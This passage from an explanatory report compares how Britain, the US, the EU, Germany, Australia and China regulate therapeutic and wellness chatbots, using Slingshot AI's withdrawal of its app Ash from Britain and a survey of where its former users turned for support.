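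Britain's rules were clearer than that suggests. The MHRA had published its guidance by February 2025, five months before Ash's British launch, and the revision history lists no later change to the entry on AI therapists. Slingshot AI could have sought certification for Ash as a device, but Britain offered no easy way to keep it a wellness product when people with clinical symptoms might use it. In the United States, the company's own classification of Ash as a wellness product has been enough so far.

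The company's complaint still has some basis. MHRA says in *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) that some mental health chatbots may be subject to device rules and others may not. The November 23 announcement opens a program in which companies, regulators and NICE will work out how to evaluate such products. The program is part of a larger project that runs until autumn 2028, according to MHRA's *Digital mental health technology*. Broader changes may follow from MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). Robinson reports in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (2026) that the government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations.

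### Where Ash's users went

The British withdrawal also provided some evidence that is lacking for Illinois, where Slingshot AI blocked Ash after the state passed its therapy law. *Generic AI or Nothing* surveyed 393 British adults who had used a "purpose-built AI wellbeing" app in the 90 days before it was withdrawn in January 2026. The paper's abstract doesn't name the app, but the results match figures about Ash that the Society for Digital Mental Health credits to Slingshot AI.

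| Main source of support after the withdrawal | Share |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI | 27% |
| None | 26% |
| Professional care | 13% |
| Other sources | About 34% |

Sixty percent said their access to support had worsened. The survey shows some users switched to products with less specialized safeguards, as critics of strict rules had predicted. But people who missed the app were probably more likely to answer, and a single survey after the withdrawal can't show whether anyone's symptoms got worse.

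The 13% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of Ash's users needed a therapist. If Ash was only for everyday stress, as its maker says, most users had no reason to find one. But the MHRA had good reason to treat such an app as medical if many of them did need a therapist.

The rules also affected OpenAI, a general-purpose AI company. It held back ChatGPT Health from Britain and the EU until it had dealt with additional compliance requirements, according to *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* (Pye, 2026). Ordinary ChatGPT remained available, so people who had lost access to Ash could use that instead.

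### The EU's Rule 11

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also defines a device by its intended purpose, such as treating or alleviating a disease. Rule 11 then classifies software by the harm that could follow from decisions based on its information:

| Possible result of a decision | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible decline in health | III |
| Serious decline in health, or surgery | IIb |
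| Other decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |

Under the EU rules, software that doesn't inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment, or monitor the body, is in Class I. Few therapeutic chatbots that count as medical devices could qualify for Class I, because choosing an exercise for a depressed user is a decision about treatment. The MHRA, Britain's regulator, expects the EU rules to put almost all mental health software that is a device in at least Class IIa. An outside reviewer, called a notified body, must assess software in Class IIa or above before it is sold.

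A generative chatbot for depression might be placed in a higher class. A bad reply to a suicidal user could contribute to a death, which would support putting it in Class III. Its maker could respond that the chatbot only suggests exercises and refers emergencies elsewhere. Rule 22 also places treatment devices in Class III if they have a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how they manage the patient. A chatbot that assessed a user's depression and adjusted its treatment based on the result might fit that description. If several rules apply, the strictest one determines the class.

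### The AI Act and its dates

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A chatbot that is a medical device will count as high-risk only if device law requires an outside review. This excludes Class I chatbots, but Rule 11 leaves very few in that class. *Ali Vaziri comments for Vogue Business on AI health chatbots* (2026), from the British law firm Lewis Silkin, says more broadly that chatbots that are medical devices will count as high-risk.

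The EU's AI Act set August 2, 2027, as the date its high-risk duties begin to apply to AI in medical devices, which is later than the August 2026 date the Society for Digital Mental Health gives for full enforcement. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the 2027 date to August 2, 2028, at the latest. Under either date, these duties don't yet apply to therapeutic chatbots.

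Under the EU's AI Act, using a general-purpose chatbot for therapy doesn't make it high-risk. The Act does require chatbots to tell people that they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious, and bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm.

### Germany's prescription apps

German public health insurers have paid for approved health apps since 2020, when a doctor or psychotherapist prescribes them. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices keeps the list of eligible apps, all of which must already be certified medical devices. The scheme doesn't cover Class III devices, so a chatbot placed in that class under Rule 22 would be ineligible.

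For a permanent listing, a company needs a comparative study showing that its app improves patients' health or care. An app with promising early data can get a provisional listing, normally for a year, while the company completes the study. The company largely sets its own price in the first year and then negotiates with the insurers. This system gives German companies a source of income that Pear Therapeutics struggled to find in the United States.

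The list includes programs for depression, anxiety and insomnia. Deprexis, which NICE also recommends, is close to a scripted chatbot. It presents CBT as a simulated dialogue, in which the user reads a passage and picks a prewritten answer that determines what comes next. No generative therapy chatbot appears to be on the list.

### Australia and China

In 2021, Australia excluded some digital mental health tools from device regulation if they follow established clinical guidelines and show users which ones. A scripted CBT program can meet this condition fairly easily because a clinician can check every reply against the guideline, whereas a generative chatbot could display the guideline and still give replies that depart from it.

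China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. Under the draft, a person would have to take over the conversation when a user explicitly threatened suicide, and the company would have to contact a guardian or emergency contact. A company with hundreds of millions of users would have difficulty finding enough staff to take over these conversations. After two hours, users would also get a reminder to take a break. These duties depend on how the chatbot behaves, so a company couldn't avoid them by calling it a wellness product.

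### One chatbot for "low mood"

Suppose a company sells a generative chatbot "for low mood". It offers CBT exercises, makes no diagnosis and doesn't mention depression.

| Place | Likely status | Outside review before sale |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Wellness product, if its design and other marketing fit | None |
| Britain | Class I device, unless clearly limited to people without clinical symptoms | None under British rules, but EU rules apply if an app store also offers it in Northern Ireland |
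| EU | Class IIa device or higher, if meant to relieve depression | By a notified body |

The EU result is less certain than the table suggests, because the regulation doesn't mention low mood and the company could argue that low mood isn't a disease. The British guidance addresses that argument directly.

If the company adds the PHQ-9 and lets everyone continue, the chatbot looks more like a treatment in all three places. In Britain, the company could try to keep the chatbot's wellness status by turning away anyone with moderate or severe symptoms (a score of 10 or more) and referring them to a doctor.
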